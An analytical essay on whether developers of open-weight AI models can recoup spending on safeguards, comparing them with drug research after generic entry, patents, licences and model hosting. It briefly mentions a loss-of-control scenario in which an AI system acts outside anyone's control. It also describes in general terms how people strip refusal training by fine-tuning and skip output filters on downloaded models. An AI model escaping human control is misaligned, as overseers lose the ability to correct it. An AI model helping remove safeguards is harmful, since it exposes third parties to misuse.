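# Can developers of open-weight AI models recoup what they spend on safety? Testing the comparison with generic drugs

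## Generic drugs, open-weight models and recouping an investment

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer pays to train it and usually also pays for safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. After release, people can run copies without paying the developer, and those with some technical skill can remove the safeguards. The developer may therefore not recoup what it spent on safeguards. Private incentives to build robust safeguards for the most capable open-weight models are currently limited, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

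Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025) found in *Missing Markets for Innovation* that companies almost stop paying for new research on a drug once it loses its legal protection and other firms sell cheap copies. If safety work on open-weight models goes unfunded for the same reason, the remedies proposed for drugs, such as prizes, are worth borrowing. If the reason is different, those remedies could be expensive and have little effect.

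### How a drug loses its exclusivity

The evidence on drugs comes from the United States, where a company may sell a new drug only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Drug Pricing* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes the trials this involves. Small trials test mainly for safety, and later ones, with up to several thousand patients, test whether the drug works. A company spends between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion on average to get a new drug on sale, according to estimates in *Incentivizing Generic Drug Repurposing for Common Diseases in the United States*, a Duke University policy memo.

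Two agencies grant drugs legal protection from competitors. The Patent and Trademark Office grants patents, which last 20 years from the date of filing. Companies tend to file when they invent a drug, often many years before they can sell it, so clinical trials use up part of the term. The FDA grants regulatory protection, which delays its own approval of competing products. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* lists periods of five years for a new chemical entity, seven for a drug against a rare disease, and three for a change that rests on new clinical studies. Exclusivity, in the broad sense, is the period in which either form of protection allows only one firm to sell the drug.

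A generic is a copy of a drug that other firms sell once exclusivity has ended. Since the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, the maker of a copy has not had to repeat the clinical trials. The FDA's *What Is the Approval Process for Generic Drugs?* explains that the maker must show that the copy has the same active ingredient and delivers the same amount to the bloodstream in about the same time. The maker must also either wait for the relevant patents to expire or challenge them, so exclusivity can end before the last patent expires. For example, the FDA approved the first generic version of Gemzar, an Eli Lilly cancer drug with US sales of about $800 million a year, on 15 November 2010. The patent on the molecule expired that day, but a patent on a method of using it had more than two years left.

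Prices then fall as more generic producers enter the market. In *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019), FDA researchers Conrad and Lutter compared prices for 181 products that first faced generic competition between 2015 and 2017. With one generic producer, the median generic price was 39% below the brand's price before generic competition. It was 54% below with two producers, 79% with four, and over 95% with six or more. These are the prices manufacturers received for drugs sold through retail pharmacies. The prices invoiced to pharmacies fell somewhat less when there were few producers. The largest falls require many producers, but 61% of the observations had only one or two.

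### Copying an old drug and researching it

The phrase "developers of off-patent generics" is ambiguous, which can undermine the comparison. It may mean the firms that make the copies. These firms pay for a factory and equivalence tests, and recover those costs from their own sales. Many evidently expect to do so, since the FDA fully approved 773 generic applications in 2023. In its web page *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, the FDA estimates the net saving from those approvals at $18.6 billion over twelve months.

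The phrase may also mean anyone who pays for new research on an old drug, typically a trial to show that it treats another disease (a "new use"). The Duke University memo reports that these developers lose interest in such studies once generics enter the market. The research is cheap and quick by industry standards because earlier trials have already shown that the drug is safe. It can take as little as three years, but someone still has to pay an estimated $300 million. The finding under test concerns these investors, not the profits of companies that copy drugs.

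### Why a costly idea that is cheap to copy may go unfunded

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new use would bring its discoverer $60 million a year for as long as nobody else could sell the drug. Five such years repay a $300 million trial. With two years left the firm loses $180 million, and with none it loses the lot, however many patients the discovery helps. Budish and colleagues write the decision as one condition. A firm invests only if

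T* × π ≥ c

where c is the cost, π is the yearly profit while the firm has the market to itself, and T* is the number of years it can expect to have it. T* already allows for the chance that the project fails, for the lower value of money that arrives late, and for the risk that something better replaces the product.

Those years can come from secrecy, as with the formula for Coca-Cola, or from legal rights that the firm can enforce. A new use for a drug cannot stay secret, because doctors have to know about it before they can prescribe the drug for it, so the firm has to rely on legal rights. When an investment needs legal exclusivity to pay off, and the law offers none or nobody can enforce it, Budish and colleagues call this a missing market. T* is then zero, and longer or broader patents do not help, because T* multiplied by any profit is still zero.

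Their leading example is metformin, a diabetes drug that has had generic versions since 2002. Researchers later found tentative evidence that it might also treat or prevent cancer, though it is still not known whether it does. A company could probably have patented that use, but it could not have known which prescriptions were for cancer, and only the patients would clearly have been liable for infringement. One oncologist who sought a commercial partner recalled that the firm lost interest when it realised its patent would expire before the results arrived.

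A recent court case shows the same difficulty from the seller's side. Amarin won approval for its drug Vascepa in 2012 to treat very high blood fats, and in 2019 for a more common use, lowering the risk of heart disease. Its rival Hikma overturned the earlier patents, leaving Amarin with patents on the heart use only. Hikma then sold a generic with a "skinny label", which leaves out the patented use, though doctors can still prescribe the generic for it. Amarin sued, but on 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that it had not plausibly alleged that Hikma took active steps to encourage infringement. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs*, expects the ruling to lower the legal risk for generic makers, and notes that brand-name firms may now have less reason to look for new uses for their drugs.

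### Weights, hosted access and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which in the full sense also come with their code and training data. Many "open" releases include little besides the weights. The weights are the part that matters for safety, because anyone who has them can change the model.

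A developer can instead keep the weights and sell hosted access, where customers send requests over the internet to a model running on computers the developer controls. The developer can charge for each request, check it for signs of abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses these powers over the copies other people run, and no one can recall those copies. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues report that Chinese military users allegedly adopted models from the American company Meta despite an explicit ban in the licence.

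Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. Most of it is for ordinary business purposes. For example, a downstream developer, meaning anyone who modifies another organisation's model, might use it to teach the model the vocabulary of insurance claims. The upstream developer, which trained and released the original, has no control over this. Fine-tuning can also be used for safeguard removal, which means altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Even fine-tuning for harmless purposes sometimes weakens a model's safety training without anyone noticing.

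*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises an objection to drawing the line at open release. Most commercial developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have removed safeguards that way. The objection is fair about vulnerability but weaker about payment, because a host can reject a suspicious training job, stop serving the resulting model, and bill the customer in the meantime.

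### Safeguards inside and around the model

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Developers often add adversarial training, in which they devise trick requests that get past the refusals and then train the model to handle those too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cat-and-mouse game, since attackers keep finding new tricks. The refusal behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so every downloaded copy includes it, and fine-tuning can alter it.

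Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check its inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against both accidents and misuse, though they require extra computing power. Users of a hosted service cannot switch them off, but anyone running a downloaded copy of the model can choose not to install them, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such safeguards trivial to disable on open-weight models.

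Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training. A model that never saw certain papers on viruses should be worse at helping someone make one, even if that person trains away its refusals. But filtering the enormous amount of text used to train a modern model is expensive and error-prone, and it can remove useful knowledge too. It also seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

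These methods differ in durability, meaning the share of a safeguard's protective effect that remains after release when some users try to remove it. A filter may keep most of its effect on a hosted service and almost none in a downloaded model. Removing data looks more promising for open release, but the developer has to pay for it before having a model to sell.

### Whom a safeguard protects

Misuse safeguards protect third parties from the model's user, such as the target of a fraud or the public at risk from a pathogen. Reliability work protects the user or buyer, for instance by keeping a shop's chatbot from giving customers wrong advice about refunds. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, but their malfunctions include loss of control, where an AI system acts outside anyone's control and the harm may not fall on the buyer.

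Reliability work and misuse safeguards overlap. The same filter can catch a careless answer and a criminal request. A company that offers a chatbot to the public will pay something to keep people from misusing it because the company's name is on the product, so for that company a misuse safeguard is partly reliability work.

Still, much of the argument depends on the distinction, because the drug comparison assumes a willing buyer. A cancer patient wants the treatment to work, so a firm with exclusivity can charge for it, and copying takes that income away. A fraudster would not pay any price for a model's refusal, and the fraudster's victims are not the developer's customers. The benefit falls on people outside the sale, which economists call an externality. A developer with perfect exclusivity over a misuse safeguard might therefore still earn very little from it. In that case, copying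 is not the reason for the low return, and preventing it would not raise the return. Reliability work looks much closer to the drug case because buyers value it, but it is uncertain what share of that value the developer can capture as income when anyone can download the improved model for free.

Judging the comparison therefore starts with the drug evidence, since a weak finding there would leave nothing to apply to AI. The next step is to match the parties in the two cases, because someone who removes a model's refusals is not obviously doing what a generic manufacturer does. The third is to establish how well safeguards hold up after release and use that to estimate the developer's return, treating misuse safeguards and reliability work separately. The behavior of open-weight developers provides a check on that estimate. If they spend heavily on safeguards despite a low estimated return,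 something in the reasoning is wrong. The choice of remedy comes last because it depends on those answers. Regulation and liability would make someone bear the cost, whereas push funding would pay for the work in advance and pull funding would pay only when somebody delivers a specified result.

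## Establishing what the drug evidence shows

The claim that companies stop researching a drug once generics arrive rests on a model of when research is profitable and a count of the new uses that companies submitted to the FDA. The model starts from the condition already given, that a firm invests only if T* × π ≥ c. Most of its detail concerns T*, the number of years the firm can expect to be the only seller.

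### How the expected years fall to zero

In the model of Budish and colleagues, a firm can protect an invention by keeping it secret or by relying on a patent or similar legal right. It picks whichever promises more time, so T* is the larger of these two quantities:

T(secret) = p(success) × p(secret) × Σ (δγη)^t, summed over every year t from launch onwards

T(patent) = p(success) × p(eligible) × p(enforce) × Σ (δγ)^t, summed over the years t from launch until the patent expires

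The p terms are, in order, the probabilities that the project works, that the firm can sell the invention without revealing the secret, that the law offers protection for this kind of invention, and that the firm can enforce that protection. The Greek letters reduce the weight of later years because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now (δ), a better product may come along (γ), and a secret may leak (η).

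As an invented example, suppose a trial takes three years and has a 30% chance of success, that ten years of protected sales would follow, and that δγ is 0.9. After discounting, the ten years are worth about 4.7 years of sales, and the chance of failure reduces that to 1.4. To break even, a trial costing $300 million then needs a new use that earns roughly $210 million a year.

T(patent) can be zero because the patent expires before the product reaches the market, as can happen when trials are very long. Lawmakers can fix this by lengthening the patent, starting its term at launch, or speeding up approval. T(patent) can also be zero because p(eligible) or p(enforce) is zero. If secrecy also fails, the result is a missing market, and changing the length or breadth of patents makes no difference. Economists have mostly concentrated on length and breadth since William Nordhaus's work in 1969.

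Patent enforcement can fail because the patent holder never learns of the infringement, as when a rival uses a patented manufacturing process inside its own factory. It can also fail when the infringers are known but not worth suing. If dozens of small overseas sellers copy a safer motorcycle helmet, the inventor can find them online and still have no practical way to stop them. American law makes patents on methods harder to enforce, because the direct infringer is whoever carries out the method. If a company patents a way of straightening teeth with a retainer and a competitor sells a copy of the retainer, the direct infringers are the people who wear it.

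Inventors can sometimes make copying easy to detect or useless. Some firms that licensed oil-refining methods designed them to require a catalyst that only those firms made, so anyone who used the methods had to buy from them.

The zeros are a simplification, since a longer patent does help a little if p(enforce) is 2%. In the model, the firm also earns no profit once imitators arrive, although brand-name drugs keep some of their customers. Budish and colleagues mention a less strict interpretation, in which 1 − p(secret) is the fraction of monopoly profit lost to imitation when there is no formal protection. A missing market is then the extreme case, and the question for any particular invention is how much profit remains after imitation.

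### Metformin and a patent that nobody can enforce

Metformin's possible use as a cancer treatment fails the secrecy condition, because federal law requires a drug's label to state each approved use. It could meet the eligibility condition, since a new use can qualify for both a patent and three years of FDA exclusivity. But the longer a drug has been on sale, the more further uses researchers have suggested in journals, and a patent application can fail because the idea is no longer new. The exclusivity only prevents the FDA from approving generics for the new use, so generics for the old uses stay on sale.

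In practice those three years seldom matter. *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses* (Sahragardjoonegani, Beall and colleagues, 2021) followed 98 such exclusivities for common conditions, on drugs that later faced generics. Only 13 outlasted the arrival of the first generic, by an average of 85 days. The others expired while the drug's original protection was still keeping generics out. But 14 of the 18 seven-year exclusivities for rare diseases outlasted the first generic's arrival, by an average of four years.

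Enforcement depends on whether a generic is on the market. Before the first generic arrives, one company sells every tablet and can set a price that reflects all the drug's uses without knowing which disease each patient has. Afterwards, a cancer patient can take the tablet that another firm sells for diabetes. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg called this "the problem of new uses" in 2005. According to Budish and colleagues, she noted that it is rarely profitable for a company to sue its own customers en masse.

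Roin (2016), in *Solving the Problem of New Uses*, argued that companies can patent new uses for existing drugs but lack the information to exploit those patents. Earlier scholars had blamed a gap in patent protection. To profit from finding that a diabetes drug also treats cancer, a company would have to charge cancer patients more than diabetics, and it cannot stop cancer patients from buying at the lower price. By Roin's figures, generics usually take 70% to 80% of the market within one to six months.

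American insurers already ask doctors what they are prescribing certain drugs for before agreeing to pay, a practice known as prior authorisation. Roin proposed giving drug companies access to that information. If he is right, p(enforce) is low because drug companies lack this information, and giving them access could raise it without changing the patents. Roin also co-wrote the NBER paper (Budish and colleagues), so his earlier argument is the source of the paper's hypothesis, not independent support for it.

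A company can instead sue the generic maker under the Patent Act if the maker actively induces infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service, somebody must infringe directly, and the maker must take active steps to encourage them, know of the patent and know that the acts infringe it. For a few years, even a skinny label looked like an uncertain defence. In *GSK v. Teva*, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld a jury verdict against Teva, which had deleted the parts of the label that GSK had identified as patented. The jury had heard about an infringing use left on the label and about press releases that called the product a "generic equivalent".

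The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Hikma v. Amarin* removed most of that uncertainty. Amarin had complained that Hikma's label did not warn against the patented heart use, that a patient leaflet mentioned side effects in people with heart disease, and that press releases referred to "generic Vascepa" and quoted combined sales figures for all uses. The Court held that for a maker to be liable, its statements must be designed to encourage infringement, and that it is not enough that a doctor could read them that way. It expressly rejected the Federal Circuit's approach in cases such as *GSK v. Teva*.

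The ruling does not protect every generic maker. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Protects ‘Skinny Label’ Generic Drug Pathway* (2026) called it "pretty fact bound", and other marketing statements could still create liability. Amarin also sued an insurer, Health Net, for including Hikma's generic on its list of covered drugs for the heart use. According to FDA Law Blog's *Long Live the Skinny Label* (2026), that claim survived a motion to dismiss, but Health Net then settled, so whether an insurer can be liable for such coverage remains undecided. An insurer is a far better defendant than a patient because it has money and can find out what a prescription is for.

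None of these cases affects the statistics on new uses, because those cover drugs approved up to 2014 and the Federal Circuit decided *GSK v. Teva* in 2020.

### Counting new uses before and after exclusivity ends

Budish and colleagues started with new drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014, keeping only the first approval of each combination of active ingredients. They left out biologics, the large molecules that companies make in living organisms, because different rules govern their protection. They also excluded some other drugs, mostly ones with no recorded patent or exclusivity, which left 990. For each drug, they recorded the dates of any later FDA approvals for new uses.

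The end of exclusivity was harder to date because more than half of the drugs had no generic during the period, and patent dates can mislead. Gemzar's second patent, for example, did not keep generics out. The researchers used the approval of a generic or the expiry of the last patent or exclusivity, whichever came first. By that measure, the median drug had a little over 13 years of exclusivity.

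The share of drugs gaining at least one new use peaks at about 7% ten years before exclusivity ends. It falls every year after that and is close to zero once exclusivity has ended. Of the 511 new uses in the data, 23 (about 5%) came after exclusivity ended.

The 95% figure somewhat overstates the result because the data stop in 2014. A drug approved in 2008, for example, contributes its early years and usually none of the years after exclusivity. The yearly rate is a better guide because it counts only the drugs under observation in each year. The pattern held when the researchers kept only the 415 drugs they could follow for five years on either side of the end of exclusivity, and when they kept only the 124 they could follow for ten. When they counted all versions of an active ingredient together, 92% of new uses still came before exclusivity ended, so companies had not simply moved the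 research to a different version of the same drug.

Broader research on the drugs continues. Each drug is the subject of about ten publicly funded papers a year throughout, while the number of privately funded papers falls. Nearly half of the drugs are in at least one active clinical trial 18 years before exclusivity ends, and that share declines steadily but never reaches zero. The trial records are a noisy measure of work on new uses because they also include safety monitoring and academic studies. So the near-total halt applies to new uses that reach approval, and scientists stay interested in the drugs much longer than companies do.

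### Did the science run out first?

A curve that falls to zero does not prove that a lack of exclusivity caused the fall, because two other explanations would produce much the same curve. Researchers may run out of good ideas for an old drug. Or a company that knows all the promising uses may hurry them to market while it still has exclusivity, leaving none to develop afterwards.

To tell these explanations apart, Budish and colleagues used accidental differences in how much patent protection drugs have left when they reach the market. Trials use up part of a drug's patent, and some diseases show quickly whether a treatment works while others take years. On the narrow measure, based on the patent that expires first, drugs have an average of 9.4 years left, but a tenth have five or less and another tenth have 15 or more. If companies ran out of useful research to do, or always finished it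 before protection ended, the extra years should make no difference.

Longer exclusivity makes a small difference. Each additional year is associated with about 0.02 more new uses per drug, a rise of 3.8% on the average of 0.52. At that rate, it would take 50 more years to produce one extra new use per drug. The effect is mainly on whether a drug gains any new use at all, which nearly three-quarters never do. Among the 256 drugs in the analysis that gained at least one, the estimated effect of longer exclusivity is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

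This test assumes that the length of a drug's trials is unrelated to how many other diseases it could treat, which may not be quite true. In the cohort studied by Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues, 12 of 22 cancer drugs gained a new use, compared with 14 of 52 drugs for nervous-system diseases. If cancer drugs also get through their trials faster, part of the apparent effect of exclusivity is due to the kind of drug. Budish and colleagues adjust for the year of approval but not for the disease.

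Their other test uses fixed-dose combinations, which put two or more drugs into a single tablet. Truvada, for example, combines two HIV drugs, emtricitabine and tenofovir. The FDA treats a combination as a new drug with its own protection, and separate generics of the ingredients are an imperfect substitute because patients find one tablet easier to take. A company can therefore still profit from a combination after the original drug has lost its exclusivity. Among 792 drugs with a single active ingredient, the chance of an approval for a combination more than doubled in the year exclusivity ended and stayed at the higher level. Approvals for new strengths, dosage forms and patient groups, some of which also keep their own protection, decline gradually. Of all further approvals, 71% came before exclusivity ended, compared with 95% of approvals for new uses.

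The combinations are good evidence that companies invest where they can enforce their rights. They are weaker evidence that undiscovered uses remain, because a company can combine two drugs for a disease that both already treat. The researchers acknowledge that some combinations may exist mainly to keep customers from switching to a generic, a practice known as product hopping.

The histories of aspirin and metformin offer better evidence on that point. It took half a century for anyone to recognise that aspirin helps the heart, and nearly forty more years for doctors to use it widely for that purpose. No company could have planned for such a use during the original patent. The same goes for metformin, since oncologists gathered most of the early evidence on its effects against cancer after generics had arrived.

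Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues separated the effect of a drug's age from the effect of approaching generic competition. They studied 197 drugs that the FDA approved from July 1997 onwards and that had generic competition by May 2020. They could separate the two effects because generics arrive at different ages for different drugs. The chance of a new use fell as generics came closer, and it was lowest after they had arrived.

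Age also explains much of the decline in new uses. The 197 drugs gained 116 new uses. If generic entry had always been five to ten years away for each drug, the model predicts they would have gained 134, only 16% more. In the years after actual generic entry, the yearly chance of a new use would have been 0.37% instead of 0.08%. Generics therefore cut the chance by nearly four-fifths, but from a level already low compared with the peak of more than 4%.

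As the researchers say, the 16% is probably an underestimate, because a company whose drug will face generics in seven years already has less reason to invest than one whose drug never will. Still, it usefully corrects the raw curve. Much of the decline in new uses is associated with a drug's age, and the loss of exclusivity removes most of the new uses that remain.

### From 0.02 uses a year to $10 trillion

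The estimate of what society loses starts from the 0.02 new uses per drug for each additional year of enforceable protection. Five more years would bring 0.10 new uses per drug, and twenty more years, a full patent term, would bring 0.40. The FDA has approved about 2,000 drugs of this type since 1962, so the estimate is 200 to 800 missing uses.

The lower figure fits surprisingly well with the cohort study, which found 18 additional uses among 197 drugs, or 0.09 per drug. The two studies are not fully independent, because they draw on overlapping FDA records, but they used different methods. The upper figure has no such support. It rests on the assumption that the twentieth extra year brings as many new uses as the first, and few of the drugs in the data had close to that much protection. Because of statistical error, the lower figure of 200 could itself be anywhere from about 80 to 320,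 based on the standard error that Budish and colleagues report.

To value each use, they assume that a new drug gives each patient one additional year of healthy life, worth $100,000, and that 10,000 patients a year take the drug, for a total of $1 billion a year. They halve this because studies find that a drug's later uses tend to bring smaller benefits than its first. At $0.5 billion each, 200 to 800 uses are worth $100 billion to $400 billion a year. They then treat this as income that lasts forever, discounted at 5% and growing by 1% a year with the population. This amounts to dividing by 0.04, which gives a present value of $2.5 trillion to $10 trillion.

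The number of patients is cautious, since industry figures put the average for specialty drugs at 40,000. Assuming that the benefits never end is less cautious, because it leaves out the possibility, which the researchers' model allows for, that better products make old ones obsolete. If the uses lost 5% of their value each year to newer treatments, the total would be roughly $1.1 trillion to $4.4 trillion. The cost of the trials matters much less, since at $300 million for each use it comes to $60 billion to $240 billion. The loss looks large under any of these assumptions, but the estimate in trillions depends on a handful of round numbers, and Budish and colleagues present it as a rough sense of scale.

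The medical values have no counterpart in AI safety, but the response of investment to protection might. In drugs, that response is modest. One reason, which Budish and colleagues take from Eisenberg, is that companies hesitate to run further trials on a drug that already sells well, because a trial might reveal bad news, such as side effects in a new group of patients, and damage the drug's whole market. Exclusivity does not remove that worry, and a company with a valuable monopoly has more to lose from bad results.

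### What doctors and public funders do without companies

Approvals are an imperfect guide to the treatment patients receive, because American doctors may prescribe a drug off-label, meaning for a use the FDA has not approved. Gupta and Kao (2024) cite estimates that 50% to 75% of cancer drug use is off-label. Some of the 200 to 800 missing uses are therefore probably happening already, although the valuation counts their whole benefit as lost. Off-label sales also give a company a reason not to seek approval even while it has exclusivity. If doctors already prescribe its drug for a second disease, a costly trial may bring few new customers.

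The main loss to patients in these cases is knowledge of whether the treatment works. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues cite research which found that 73% of off-label uses had little or no scientific support. Doctors sometimes guess correctly, as when they used the heart drug propranolol for a common blood-vessel growth in infants before a large randomised trial confirmed that it works. But they also gave many postmenopausal women hormones to prevent heart disease, until better evidence showed that the treatment raised the risk of stroke, heart attack and blood clots.

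Governments and charities pay for some of the missing trials. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the largely publicly funded RECOVERY trial in Britain showed that dexamethasone, a cheap, old steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients. But such trials are the exception. Roin reports that American industry spent $35.3 billion on clinical trials in 2008, compared with the federal government's $3.0 billion. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, can usually afford the early trials of a new use but not the large late ones that would settle whether it works. Some proposals would use prizes and purchase commitments to fill this gap.

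Metformin eventually got a large trial, but only for breast cancer. The MA.32 trial, funded mainly by public and charitable money, gave metformin or a placebo to more than 3,600 patients without diabetes. Results published in 2022 showed that the drug did not keep the cancer from returning. For many other cancers, and for prevention, the evidence still comes largely from observational studies and small trials, often in people who were already taking metformin for diabetes.

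## Matching the parties: who copies, who modifies and who pays

The drug finding concerns a firm that pays for research but cannot charge the people who benefit from it. Applying it to open-weight models requires counterparts for that firm and for the companies and patients that use its work without paying. The table gives the closest matches. A hosting company here is a business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers and sells access to it.

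| Drug | Open-weight model | What they have in common | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originator | Upstream developer | Pays for the research before anyone benefits | The developer ends its own exclusivity |
| Generic maker | Hosting company | Sells the same product without having paid for the research | The host may need the developer's permission |
| Prescriber | Downstream developer | Fits a general product to a particular case | A doctor cannot change what is in the tablet |
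| Patient | User | Uses the product | Some users want the safeguard gone |
| No counterpart | Person who removes safeguards | None | Destroys the benefit instead of copying it |

### Hosts and modifiers

Companies that host open-weight models are the closest equivalent to generic drug makers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $15 per million output tokens. By contrast, a drug with that many generic makers typically sells for less than a twentieth of its price before generics.

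First-day prices may fall, but there is reason to expect a smaller fall than with drugs. A tablet usually costs little to make. A company hosting Kimi K3 doesn't have to pay for the research, but it still has to pay for expensive hardware to run the 1.56-terabyte model for every answer.

Downstream developers are a looser match for doctors because they change the product itself, and can do so with little computing power. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate that training a large model takes about 10^25 calculations, spread over several months and thousands of processors. A common fine-tuning method trains only 0.1% to 1% as many parameters and can run on one processor. They also mapped how models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, derive from one another. Half of the links were fine-tunes, and another third were adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour.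 Compressed copies, which are the closest to generics, made up 10%.

Those shares cover only the models that people publish. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement reports over 400 million downloads of its Gemma models and more than 100,000 variants, about 4,000 downloads per variant. Automated systems can download the same file many times, so downloads are not a count of users, but plain copying still seems far more common than publishing a modified version.

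Doctors also need a licence to practise, and patients can sue them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that drug regulation depends on licensed professions and courts, and that their equivalents in AI are at an early stage. They ask whether a regulator could approve advanced models before release, as the FDA approves drugs, and think the fit is currently poor. A drug is an identifiable molecule, whereas anyone in the distribution chain can alter a model's risks, which makes it hard to define a new product. They see the biggest obstacles as enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

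They note in passing that a drug company has to claim its molecule to get a patent, which helps regulators know who is developing what. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model has nothing to claim, and so lacks that reason to come forward.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare generic makers with downstream developers rather than hosts. The comparison suits their question of whether a modified product is still safe. They suggest that modifiers might have to show that it is, much as generic makers have to show equivalence. Like Carpenter and Ezell, they are concerned with approval. Recouping costs depends on who can sell the product without having paid for the research, so the host is the better match for that question.

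### Giving up exclusivity by choice

The median drug in Budish and colleagues' data had a little over 13 years of exclusivity. Moonshot had eleven days of exclusivity with Kimi K3 before it published the weights. It began selling access through its own platform on 16 July, according to the blog Interconnected. Many developers publish the weights on the day they announce a model, so they have no exclusive period.

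Exclusivity lets a drugmaker earn back what it spends on the trials behind a drug's first use, so mainly the later research goes unfunded. An open-weight developer has no protected period in which to earn back even the first round of safety work. All its spending on safeguards is therefore like spending on a drug trial that ends after generics have arrived.

Unlike a drug firm, which cannot restore an expired patent, a developer that cannot recoup its costs can keep its next model closed or delay publishing the weights. If it publishes anyway, it presumably expects something in return, and that return may pay for some safety work too. In some cases, a safeguard may make the release possible. A person close to Meta said the company does not release models it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from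 Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). If a safeguard made such a release possible, it would be worth as much to Meta as the release itself.

### What stays secret

Trade secret law protects information only while its owner keeps it secret, so publishing a model's weights permanently ends any such protection for the weights themselves.

Some products stay hard to copy even when anyone can buy one. Budish and colleagues give the example of a Japanese rice cooker whose maker designed the key component to break if anyone takes the machine apart. Similarly, a rival may know what is in a vaccine but not how to make a stable and safe version. With model weights, the file is the product, so a rival can copy it, including the effects of any refusal training, without knowing how the developer trained it.

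The developer can still keep its training data and methods private. Anyone can copy the finished model, but a rival would find it harder to build the same safeguards into a different one. The developer can also reuse the methods in its next model or in a hosted service. In the investment condition, p(secret) is close to zero for the safeguards in a published model and higher for the methods behind them, unless the developer publishes those too.

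How much this matters depends on how a company earns its money. Budish and colleagues cite a 1986 survey in which the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how many of their recent inventions they would have developed without patents. Firms in industries such as textiles and office equipment, where key processes could be kept secret, said the lack of patents would have made no difference. Drug firms said they would not have developed most of their inventions. A company that sells only hosted access resembles the textile firms, but it moves closer to the drug firms if it publishes its weights.

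### What the law can cover

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A developer could perhaps patent a method of safety training, but the patent would do little against someone who removes the safeguard and so is no longer using the invention. It might stop a rival from training the same safeguard into another model, but the rival would do this on its own computers, where the patent holder could not see it. Owners of patented manufacturing processes have much the same difficulty detecting their use inside a competitor's factory.

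Copyright looks more promising, since it covers altered versions of a work as well as exact copies. But it is uncertain whether it covers weights, because American copyright protects the work of human authors and an automated process sets a model's weights. Some licences are written as if copyright applies. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement (2026), for example, includes "learnt weights" in its definition of a "work of authorship", but a company cannot create a copyright by defining one. According to ivetayuskeselieva.pages.dev's *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, the basic concepts of open-source licences, such as "source code" and "derivative work", are also based on the assumption that people can read the licensed material.

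A licence can still work as a contract, in which the user accepts conditions in return for the model. But a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets an altered copy from a stranger may never have seen the original terms. This is probably common, judging by a February 2026 audit by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, as reported by ivetayuskeselieva.pages.dev. In the audit, 95.8% of the models labelled "permissive" on Hugging Face lacked the licence text that such licences require, and the required notice crediting the model reached the final application in only 5.75% of cases.

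### What current licences forbid

Some recent licences do forbid safeguard removal. The October 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License ends the rights of anyone who disables or weakens a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A company can therefore swap NVIDIA's filter for its own but cannot delete it without a replacement. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bars users from any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Meta otherwise allows fine-tuning, so a breach depends on what the fine-tuning does to the model, and Meta usually cannot see that.

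Use policies and refusal training often cover the same ground. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, where the risks that Meta tried to reduce through training correspond to the uses its licence prohibited. Refusals help enforce the licence because the model declines many of the requests that the user has agreed not to make. If someone removes the refusals, only the user's agreement still restricts those requests.

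Several developers have since published models on looser terms. NVIDIA's 2026 agreement has no guardrail clause, and its "irrevocable" licence ends only if the user brings certain patent or copyright lawsuits. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* prohibited a list of uses, but Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict use. Meta released Muse Glimmer under the same licence in September 2026. Willison (2026) considered this an improvement on the old Llama licences.

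Moonshot has tightened its licence terms, but to protect its income. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to a standard permissive licence, which required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a hosting business with revenue above $20 million over twelve months "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before any commercial use. The threshold applies to all revenue of the company and its affiliates, not just revenue from K3. Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it.

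Four companies are a small sample, but they show that a developer can claim exclusivity over hosting when it wants to. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 gives that exclusivity away, so hosting is not strictly a missing market. The agreements that Moonshot requires might also help explain why most hosts matched its price, though the terms of any such agreements are not public.

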